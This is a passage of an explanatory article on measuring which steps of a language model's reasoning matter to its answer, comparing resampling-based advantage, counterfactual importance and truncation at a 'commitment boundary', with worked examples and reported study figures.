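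In their example, a model's reasoning on a geometry problem contains two sentences that check for mistakes. The first suggests that the model may have made an error in the problem setup. It does not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, so its advantage is 0. The second suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, which leads the model to a wrong sign. The chance rises from about 52% to about 94%, so the advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Both sentences begin "Alternatively, maybe", and a reader could hardly tell from the wording that only the second mattered.

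Du and colleagues estimated each chance from 50 continuations. A difference of 0.42 is more than five times its standard error and very unlikely to be noise, but a difference of 0.10 between chances near 0.5 is only about as large as its standard error. To pool evidence from neighbouring steps, they looked for places where the chance jumps and then stays at its new level. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the chance by more than 0.10. In a small model without its thinking mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

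Unlike counterfactual importance, advantage has a sign, so it shows whether a step led towards the answer or away from it. It also ignores shifts among other answers. More importantly, its baseline is everything the model might write at that point, including the same step in other words, while counterfactual importance leaves those repetitions out.

In the base-16 example, with invented numbers, the model reaches 19 in 80% of runs if it starts converting to decimal and in 20% if it does something else.

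| How often the model starts converting anyway | Advantage | Counterfactual importance | Runs left to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 of 100 |
| 98% | 0.80 − 0.79 = 0.01 | 0.83 | 2 of 100 |

In the bottom row, the conversion matters as much as in the top row, but its advantage is almost zero because the model would have converted the number anyway. Its counterfactual importance is still 0.83 in principle, but two runs without the conversion are too few to estimate it. If all 100 runs began with the conversion, there would be no other runs to compare them with. Resampling therefore gives little information about the steps a model is most certain to take.

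Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage, and argue that this is correct because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict from how the model usually behaves. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the turning points in a solution. But an advantage of 0.01 does not show that the answer didn't depend on the conversion.

If every step has an advantage near zero, the prompt may have influenced the answer instead. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting the verdict. The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it. When given the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time. The cue had apparently determined most of the answers before the reasoning began.

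### Stopping the reasoning early

Truncation also avoids gaps, because it removes every later sentence that could contain a dangling pronoun or restate a missing step. It takes much less computation too. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) argue that altering a step gives noisy results because the outcome depends on how the model interprets the altered text. Instead, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and have the model answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues did, and they record its confidence.

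The sentence that raises confidence most marks what Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 43–68% of the reasoning in that model, depending on the task, and after only 13–23% in a version of Gemma 4. The models often went on to express doubts and check their work, but this rarely affected the answer. These figures cover only cases where the reasoning clearly helped, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions the model could answer without it.

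To test the boundary, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning by up to 5 in either direction.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The contrast is large, but the two conditions are not quite comparable. When Scalena and colleagues changed the later numbers, the model still had the intact reasoning up to the boundary. When they changed the earlier ones, they also cut everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct version to use. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the model evidently uses at least some of that part of its reasoning.

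Truncation measures what the model can answer at a given point, while resampling measures where it is likely to end up, and the two can differ widely. Du and colleagues found that in 61% of its responses, a small model in thinking mode was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards. It may not yet have had an answer to give at that step. Truncation also attributes the answer to the sentence that completes a calculation rather than the earlier one that started it, as in the base-16 problem. It is therefore a good test of when a model settles on its answer, but less useful for finding out why.

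### What resampling cannot measure

Resampling estimates the effect of writing this step instead of the model's usual alternatives, including the effect of all the later text that follows from it. The 0.42 in the geometry problem therefore includes the effect of the later sentences in which the model found and corrected the wrong sign. It doesn't show whether the model drew on the original doubt when it wrote its answer, or only on the corrected coordinates.

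An experimenter who wants to know what the model reads from a step has to hold the later text fixed, which brings back the earlier problems. Deleting the multiplication in the TV problem leaves the answer in the next sentence, where the model can still read it. Changing 7.2% to 6% only in the multiplication creates a contradiction, while changing it everywhere tests several sentences at once. Blocking attention to the step may come closest to testing that step alone, if the experimenter can show that the model still behaves normally.

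Computation is another limit. Resampling 100 times at each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations for one piece of reasoning, or roughly 30 million tokens at the average length in *Thought Anchors*. *Thought Branches* describes a design that needs less computation, for questions about a model's general habits. The researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, collected 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a CV, and resampled only once from each sentence. They then averaged over groups of similar sentences and found, for example, that remarks that the applicant was overqualified made an interview less likely. This design can't measure the effect of a particular sentence in a particular case.

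An experimenter also needs to see a model's full reasoning and make the model continue from the middle of it. Levy and colleagues studied two open models partly because they had no such access to ChatGPT or Claude.

Resampling doesn't transfer directly to documents either. In a model's own reasoning, the natural alternatives to a sentence are the others the model might have written at that point. A news story or a patient's history has a different author, so the model's samples aren't natural alternatives there. If the model rewrote everything after the sentence under test, it would replace the facts that the question is about. If it rewrote only that sentence, it would be infilling, which can restore what the experimenter removed. For a document, it is safer to make a repaired deletion and then resample all of the model's reasoning about each version.
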